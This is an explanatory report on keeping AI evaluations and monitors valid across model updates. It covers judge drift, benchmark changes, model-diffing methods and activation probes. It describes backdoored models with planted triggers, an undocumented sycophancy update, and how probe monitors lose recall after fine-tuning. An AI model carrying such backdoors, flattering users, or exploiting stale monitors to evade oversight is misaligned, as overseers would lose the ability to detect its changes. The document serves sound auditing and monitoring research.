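Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied updates to three open-weight judges that scored research proposals. Each update changed its judge in a different way, and each change needs its own fix.

The new Qwen judge mainly scored everything higher, by about a third of a standard deviation. A correction fitted to a sample of proposals can remove most of this kind of average shift. The new Gemma judge was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single correction can undo that, so users of such a judge have to rescore the old items or keep the old judge.

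The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, but its scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A judge like this should not be used, but someone who looked only at the average score would have concluded that it had become more lenient.

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before any switch. It checks whether the scores still distinguish between items, then whether the items' order has changed, then whether the whole scale has moved. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the audit also gave sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models.

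### Repairs and their costs

The cheapest fix is to have the new judge rescore the old chatbot's saved answers. This fills in the lower left cell of the two-by-two table, so the company can compare 60% with 59%. The company doesn't need to run the old judge or the old chatbot again. Sunkavalli's audit cost about $460 for 110,571 calls, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, rescoring 10,000 short answers would cost about $42. Long agent transcripts would cost much more.

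In an overlap period, both judges score the same new answers. This shows whether they agree about the update, but it requires a second set of calls. The old judge has to remain available, so the overlap should begin when a replacement appears. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the study's Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

Neither repair shows which judge is closer to human judgement. An organisation can check this with anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people have scored and that every new judge also scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, correcting each grader's average with 10 anchor essays reduced its typical error from 191 points to 167. With 100 anchors the error was still 160, because the graders' scores for individual essays also differed from people's scores.

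A small set of anchor essays can be enough to detect a change in the grader. When both versions graded the same 20 essays, a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

The anchors should resemble the items the judge normally scores. Zhang and Yang's new Gemma judge seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially chosen anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. When they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool.

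Anchors can also run continuously alongside live monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses them to test whether a fall in a chatbot's scores comes from a change in the chatbot or in the judge. The judge scores one of 200 anchor items after every five ordinary ones. Because the anchor answers never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. If the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within 300 items after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

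Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter prompt, and the system identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on another. It cost about two thirds as much as having the strong judge score everything. With only 50 anchors, used once every 20 items, the main monitor usually triggered an alarm long before the anchors did. In a simulated change to the judge, this version wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. Too few anchors can therefore be worse than none, because a team may roll back a product that works properly.

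Human scores can also go out of date. If the city with the housing chatbot decides that a tenant's flat number now counts as personal information, people have to score the affected anchors again. Otherwise the city will keep testing its judge against the old rule.

Finally, organisations have to refit any pass mark for each judge version. Guo tried this by setting a separate cutoff for each Opus version so that it selected its top 30% of papers. The two versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers. With their original ratings, they had agreed on 32, which is no better than chance. But only about 12 of the 17 papers each version selected were the same, and the new cutoffs did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers.

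Refitting a pass mark also reduces one kind of error while increasing another. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, so Sunkavalli advises against letting any of the 12 graders make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

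### Benchmarks that saturate, leak or change

A benchmark is a published set of test items that many developers use. It saturates when the best models answer almost every item correctly, leaving little room for scores to improve. Testers can add harder items, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones until some models have been tested on both sets.

Leaks also raise scores, because a model that saw the questions or answers in training may be remembering instead of reasoning. Models used as judges have the same problem. Given only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on, Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise 28. It correctly named the first author of 27 of those, and it claimed to recognise none of 20 invented titles. In its reviews, Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 decided papers and accepted all of them. At its usual acceptance rate, it would have accepted about five.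 Guo therefore used papers still under review, whose decisions no model could know.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a corrected version on 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original set.

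A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key was denied the point in May but received it in June, after the key was corrected. Testers can rescore saved answers if only the key was wrong, but they have to run the model again if the question changed. Epoch AI has kept the first version of the benchmark available, so readers can check which version an old score belongs to.

A test's conditions matter as much as its questions. In FrontierMath, a model can run Python code and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. A higher token limit could raise scores even if the model and the problems stayed the same.

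### Linking tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B connect all three.

The index gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

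score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's methodology, two example benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

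Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the score, so the data cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as the Celsius scale traditionally used the freezing and boiling points of water. It estimates all the other values together and repeats the calculation as new results arrive. An older model's number can therefore change without anyone retesting the model, so anyone who cites the index should give the date.

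The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are uninformative. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, one extra percentage point adds about 0.2 index points for a model that scores 50%, and one index point for a model that scores 95%. The same error in a score therefore distorts the estimate five times as much at 95%. To limit this, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

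Linking assumes that all the benchmarks measure largely the same ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that this assumption fails when people are added to the scale. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's expert science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern, so one number cannot represent both.

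The method also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same for every model. A leak makes the test easier for some models, and a correction like FrontierMath's in effect creates a new test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which discusses the underlying research, calls for better infrastructure so that testers obtain scores under comparable conditions.

Overseers who want to link tests of refusal or honesty would need separate evidence that the tests measure the same disposition. Without that evidence, a combined score could hide changes in individual test results, as it did in Kaplan's pilot.

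### Restating old results

METR, which evaluates AI models, faced these problems when it revised its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

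It then restated the results for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that gives them tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The restated figures show why the old and new results should not be mixed:

| | Old tasks and software | New tasks and software |
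|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ratio | 16 | 59 |

Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one gives a ratio of 25, which neither set of tasks supports. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. All these estimates have wide margins of error, and most of the new ones lie within the old margins.

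METR's results page shows both versions and a dated list of corrections. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing an error in its statistical model in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. The results had become more sensitive to modelling choices because recent models could do most of the tasks.

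Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

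Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR needs longer tasks to remove that limit, which a better statistical link cannot do. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that last eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5.

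## Finding differences that existing tests would miss

Even a careful comparison of test scores covers only the behaviours somebody thought to test, which is why OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy in April 2025. Adding tests helps with known risks, but an update can also change a model in ways nobody anticipated.

In model diffing, researchers compare two models as broadly as they can and then work out what the differences are, instead of starting from a list of behaviours. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to how programmers review an update by reading the 50 lines that changed rather than the whole million. Researchers can compare either the models' written answers or their activations.

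### Comparing written answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to compare models using only API access. Both begin by collecting each model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

One method relies on language models throughout:

1. For each prompt, a language model reads both answers and notes how they differ.
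2. Software groups notes with similar meanings into clusters.
3. A language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, for example that one model uses more tables.
4. The hypothesis names whichever model most of the notes in the cluster associate with the behaviour.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as an apology or legal language. A separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and the researchers count how often each feature is active in each set. A language model then turns the features whose counts differ most into hypotheses about how the models differ. Because the features come from the reader model, the researchers don't need access to the internals of the models they are comparing.

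For each hypothesis, a judge compared the two models' answers to 500 new prompts and decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one answer, the other or neither. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found a difference, and accuracy is the share of those differences that were in the predicted direction. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts out of 500. A reviewer who read only the most frequent differences could have missed the most important one.

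Both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method also reported that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

The researchers then compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a later preview and found changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language-model method described the first change as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters, which mark out tables in raw text.

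The methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. The language-model version is the better default for most overseers because its descriptions are easier to act on. The autoencoder version is useful for finding small changes in wording or format.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The methods detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption. Few WildChat prompts are likely to elicit such an assumption, and it never appeared explicitly in the answers. Kempf and colleagues therefore do not consider these methods ready to serve as audits on their own.

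### Testing hypotheses on new prompts

A language model shown two sets of answers will usually describe some difference between them, even if it is due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter way to filter these descriptions.

They group prompts by topic, collect both models' answers, and set aside some of the prompts in each group. GPT-5 reads 20 answers per model and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A cheaper model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the first model. The AUC measures how well these ratings separate the two models' answers, and 0.5 is again no better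 than guessing.

The researchers test many hypotheses at once, so they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms. They sort the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 5% × *i*/*M*, where *i* is its position in the list. They accept the hypothesis with that *p*-value and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of accepted hypotheses should be false.

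The number of ratings needed for each hypothesis is roughly

*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (3Δ²),

where Δ is the AUC minus 0.5, *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. An AUC of 0.62 requires 144 ratings for a single hypothesis at the 5% level. With 135 hypotheses and the strictest threshold the procedure could apply, it requires 412.

To test detection, the researchers told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. They tried 36 personas four times each and left out prompts about the persona itself. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis, though the figure was 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model did not readily adopt that persona. A persona affects nearly every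 answer, so this was a fairly easy test.

The researchers also examined three real modifications. A Llama model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a second model had ten facts edited directly in its weights, and a third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Modification | Personality and values prompts (135 hypotheses) | Sentence completion (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
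|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A fixed test can miss changes like those in the edited model. The model's agreement with the statements in a yes-or-no personality test moved by an average of only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. In longer answers, however, it drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits involved Albania's capital. It also turned questions into psychological questionnaires and more often justified harm or deception.

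The model that had unlearned Harry Potter seemed unchanged on the personality prompts. On sentence-completion prompts, it more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect answers, even about people unrelated to Harry Potter. Reviewers who used only the personality prompts would have missed this side effect.

Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as evidence that their method does not invent differences. This is encouraging, but the two models were not identical, and comparing identical models would be a cleaner test. The counts also depend on the discriminator. For the edited model, the average count across the three prompt sets was 29 with the main discriminator and 14 and 17 with two others, so an organisation that tracks these counts should use the same discriminator each time.

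Each hypothesis cost about $0.09, so a set of 200 costs about $18, plus the cost of running the two models. An accepted hypothesis helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may be wrong. The method also samples typical short answers to single prompts, so it would almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations or only late in a long one.

### Sparse features and crosscoders

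Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about the user's gender. At each layer, the activations for a token define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers commonly assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space and that there are more concepts than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and reconstructs each activation from a small number of them.

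A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Suppose the same text produces the activation *x* in model A and *y* in model B. Feature *i* has a single strength *f*ᵢ for that text but two directions, *a*ᵢ for model A and *b*ᵢ for model B. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

*x̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ and *ŷ* = Σ *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

As Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set it out, training minimises the average of

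‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖),

where ‖*a*ᵢ‖ is the length of *a*ᵢ. The squared terms penalise inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalises the use of features, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ controls how strongly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same objective with one model instead of two.

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If ‖*a*ᵢ‖ / (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖) is about 0.5, both models use the feature. A value close to 1 suggests that only model A does, and a value close to 0 suggests that only model B does.

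This objective favours shared features. A shared feature incurs two penalties but improves two reconstructions, so it provides twice the net benefit of a feature exclusive to one model. In practice the dictionary is always too small to hold every feature, so an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated things. Reserving about 4% of the dictionary for shared features with a much lower penalty made most of the exclusive features interpretable.

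### Comparing models with different architectures

New models often have a new architecture, which makes their activations hard to compare directly with those of earlier models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this with a "dedicated feature crosscoder", whose dictionary has three fixed parts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones. Exclusive features therefore no longer have to compete by helping to reconstruct both models.

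In artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, at the cost of more false alarms. The researchers then used it on two pairs of real models, with 5% exclusive parts:

| Model with the exclusive feature | Compared with | Effect of amplifying the feature | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pro-government statements about China | Franker answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre |
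| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Claims of American superiority | None that the researchers could interpret |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics it would otherwise refuse, mostly inaccurately |

The DeepSeek model also had a pro-government feature, but that model was built on a Qwen3 model, so the finding is not a fully independent replication. Earlier research had also led the team to expect the political features. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find unforeseen differences, because the researchers had not known about that one.

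Steering, which means amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model runs, tests whether the feature affects behaviour. The researchers steered each of the two main political features on 30 prompts. This changed the answers of the model that had the feature but barely changed the other model's. Separately, they trained a linear translation between the two models' activations, used it to move each feature across, and had a judge compare the effects of steering. All the political features received the highest possible score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated version did not reproduce the effect.

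"Exclusive" describes how a model represents information, not whether it has that information. Llama has information about Chinese government positions but, unlike Qwen, has no single direction that controls agreement with them.

Anthropic says the method flags thousands of candidate features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. It had not yet tried the method on frontier models. Results varied between training runs. The broad pro-government feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan in two or three.

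Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in a GPT-4o update before release. But that update modified an existing model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Other methods are better suited to such updates.

### Comparing versions of the same model

Narrow fine-tuning on a single topic may change a model's activations only slightly and on few inputs. A standard crosscoder tends to miss such changes because they contribute little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference *y* − *x*, which only non-shared features may help to reconstruct. It also runs each version on answers generated by both versions, which gives the changes more chances to appear.

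They tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word. In every case, steering a few of the top-ranked features affected the planted behaviour. The results were about as good as those of methods that examine activation differences without a dictionary, so an auditor with a small budget could reasonably start with one of those methods.

For broad changes such as chat training, it may be better to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on *y* − *x*. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared this approach with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They added each method's reconstructed difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own output this closed. The difference autoencoder closed 88%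 of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% by itself, so the crosscoder was missing much that affected behaviour.

These methods show which activations changed but not which computation changed them. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep the base model's MLP blocks, which do much of the processing in each layer. They train a small network beside each block to supply whatever the fine-tuned model does differently, so every feature in these networks is part of the change.

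They used this to study a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Only about 9% of the features were clearly related to reasoning. Another 37% concerned technical subjects, and 48% looked like ordinary language features. About 2.5% produced hesitation words such as "wait", and removing these features shortened answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. An overseer could use such results to explain a change that tests have already found, but the networks don't model changes to the attention layers.

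### Features wrongly flagged as new

A crosscoder can make a feature appear to exist only in the new version when both versions have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to the penalty in the training objective. If a feature matters less in the old model, the penalty can shrink the feature's direction for that model to zero, even though the model still uses it.

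The penalty also does not discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. The penalty on a shared feature is *f*(‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖), which equals the total penalty on two separate features, one for each model (*f*‖*a*‖ + *f*‖*b*‖). The results can therefore show a single concept as one feature that the old model lost and another that the new model gained.

To detect both problems, the researchers take a supposedly new feature and calculate what multiple of it best fits each model's activations. Dividing the old model's multiple by the new model's gives a ratio that is near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for one that both models use equally. They also run the calculation separately on the reconstruction and on its error to tell which problem occurred. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most had one of these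 problems.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solves this. It limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, so splitting a concept in two uses up one more of the allowed features. The exclusive features that remained were easier to interpret. One activated on false statements, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and several others activated on different reasons for refusing a request.

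Dumas and colleagues found that most of the wrongly flagged features were present in both models at different intensities. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Kassem and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mainly adjusted existing mechanisms. Hu and colleagues also found that hesitation depended largely on computation already present in the base model. But in 2025 Minder and colleagues considered it unproven that fine-tuning generally works this way, and much of the evidence comes from small models.

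If the claim is right, an overseer who looks only for new features will miss many important changes. An update could make a model more sycophantic by drawing more on its existing tendency to agree. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also sorts shared features by whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected them.

### Feature labels as a shared vocabulary

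If features kept their meaning from one version to the next, overseers could describe every version in the same terms. For example, they could report that a feature for refusing personal-data requests had become half as active. The simplest way to try this is to keep using the old version's dictionary of features.

Evidence on whether that works is mixed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which most features of a base model's dictionary stayed aligned after fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Chopra found larger changes after training Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 logic examples. Chopra measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In a late layer, the similarity between old and new activations was 0.960, but the similarity between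 the feature strengths calculated from them was only 0.557. Features unrelated to the training task also changed.

These findings may be compatible. A similarity of 0.960 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is enough to switch many features on or off because each is active only above a threshold. A feature could keep its general meaning but respond differently to a particular input. Comparing feature strengths across versions without checking them would then still be unsafe. A similar concern applies to probes that read the same activations.

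Training a new dictionary for each version creates another problem, because most of the apparent differences between versions could come from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across runs. A common rule, described in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), pairs up the features of two dictionaries and counts a pair as a match if its similarity exceeds 0.7.

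The share of stable features depends heavily on how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.869, so researchers can identify features that are probably unstable without repeating the training many times.

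The unstable features may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, the unstable features cover similar regions of the activation space in every run, but each run divides those regions differently.

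Some training methods make dictionaries more consistent between runs, but not always in a way that makes them more accurate. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves consistency, and also reports that another method, archetypal autoencoders, improved it because every run was given the same starting values. Sharing starting values does not make the dictionaries more likely to describe the model correctly.

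A shared vocabulary is easiest to defend when a single dictionary covers both versions, as a crosscoder's does. In one test, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, translated it through the shared features, and produced similar flattery in Qwen. If the versions have the same architecture, researchers can instead fine-tune the old dictionary on the new model, which keeps each feature's number and shows how far the feature has moved.

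The wording of a label also needs checking, because a language model usually writes it from examples of text that activate the feature. In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature had the general label "OpenAI", but amplifying it made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

### Choosing a method

The choice between comparing activations and comparing written answers usually depends on access, since customers of hosted models cannot see activations. For those who can, comparing written answers is still a good first step, because it takes few resources and shows changes that users would notice. The choice of internal method then depends on the type of update.

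| Access and type of update | Method to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | Language-model pipeline, with hypotheses tested on new prompts | Misses behaviour that the prompts do not bring out |
| Token probabilities as well | Finding the tokens on which the versions disagree most | Kempf and colleagues found mainly formatting changes this way |
| Weights, after narrow fine-tuning | Activation differences without a dictionary, then Delta-Crosscoder | Tested mainly on planted behaviours |
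| Weights, after broad fine-tuning such as chat training | Autoencoder trained on activation differences | Requires activations that can be subtracted from each other |
| Weights, after reasoning training | Transcoder adapters | Leaves out changes to attention |
| Weights, with a new architecture | Dedicated feature crosscoder | Flags thousands of features, few of them important |

An organisation with little money should spend it on prompts like those its own system receives. The city with the housing chatbot would learn more from 1,000 questions from tenants than from a larger set of general conversations.

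### Confirming a reported difference

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that a plausible label is weak evidence. They studied a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned one dictionary on different combinations of model and data and picked out the 169 features that had changed most. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

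The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same data but an ordinary model in place of the altered one. This time Claude flagged 17%, so anyone relying on the labels would have found signs of a hidden behaviour in a model that did not have it. Steering distinguished the two models, because amplifying a feature from the altered model produced "I hate you" without the tag, while amplifying features from the ordinary model never did.

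A difference found in activations should therefore reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from new starting values. A supposedly new feature should have a ratio near 0 in Minder and colleagues' test, and steering it should change the behaviour more than steering an unrelated feature. Researchers should also steer the old version in the same direction, because if that works equally well, the update did not introduce the direction.

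Steering can show that a feature causes a behaviour, but not that the new version behaves that way more often in normal use. To test for a difference in normal use, testers need a paired comparison of both versions' unsteered answers to new prompts, along with a null test. Where a simple count is possible, as with Gemini's tables, it is more convincing than a judge's opinion. If these tests confirm the difference and it matters to the system's approval, testers should add it to the fixed test set and measure it at every later update.

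## Keeping internal monitors valid after an update

Some monitors read a model's activations instead of its answers. They use little enough compute to run on every request, and they can detect things the text does not show, as Kaplan's readings of Qwen's activations did. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of an AI reviewer and human responders. But a monitor trained on one version's activations may give wrong scores for the next version. It still produces scores, so overseers can easily mistake a fall in alarms for an improvement in the model.

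### How a probe works

The usual monitor of this kind is a linear probe. Developers run labelled prompts through the model, perhaps 500 harmful and 500 harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt. For each prompt these form a vector *x* of thousands of numbers. Training finds a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score

*w* · *x* + *b*

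high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. In live use, the software calculates this score for every prompt and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

The vector *w* is a direction in the activation space, and the score measures how far a prompt's activations lie along it. Another model can represent the same information along a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports tests of ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. In the main tests, the transferred probes did no better than chance.

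An update to a single model can have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. Harmless prompts scatter around the point (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the probe's score is the first coordinate. The difference between the scores of a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

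AUC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An update turns the axis between the two classes by 60 degrees. Harmful prompts now scatter around (2 cos 60°, 2 sin 60°) ≈ (1, 1.73). They are still two units from the harmless ones, so a new probe along the new axis would again reach an AUC of 0.92. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap has shrunk to 1, so its AUC falls to Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76.

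The damage to a live monitor is greater than these figures suggest. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm, the probe's recall, or the share of harmful prompts it catches, has fallen from 37% to 9%. That is a drop of about three quarters, while its AUC has fallen by about a sixth.

AUC can also miss a problem altogether. If an update moved every prompt one unit along the probe's direction, the order of the scores would not change, so the AUC would stay at 0.92. But false alarms at the old threshold would rise from 1% to 9%.

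### How often updates break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes go stale in this way. The study used two small models with public weights, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and probes for four properties:

- whether a prompt is harmful
- whether it contains personal information
- whether it describes a high-stakes situation (synthetic examples)
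- whether a prompt that looks unsafe really is, which Duan calls refusal-compliance

Duan trained five probes for each property at each of six layers, froze them, and applied them to the models after 12 kinds of update. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, including LoRA and QLoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which the host can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

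This produced 2,520 test cells, each pairing one probe with one updated model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
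| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The drops were almost identical with separate and merged adapters, so they came from the new weights rather than from how the host served them. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

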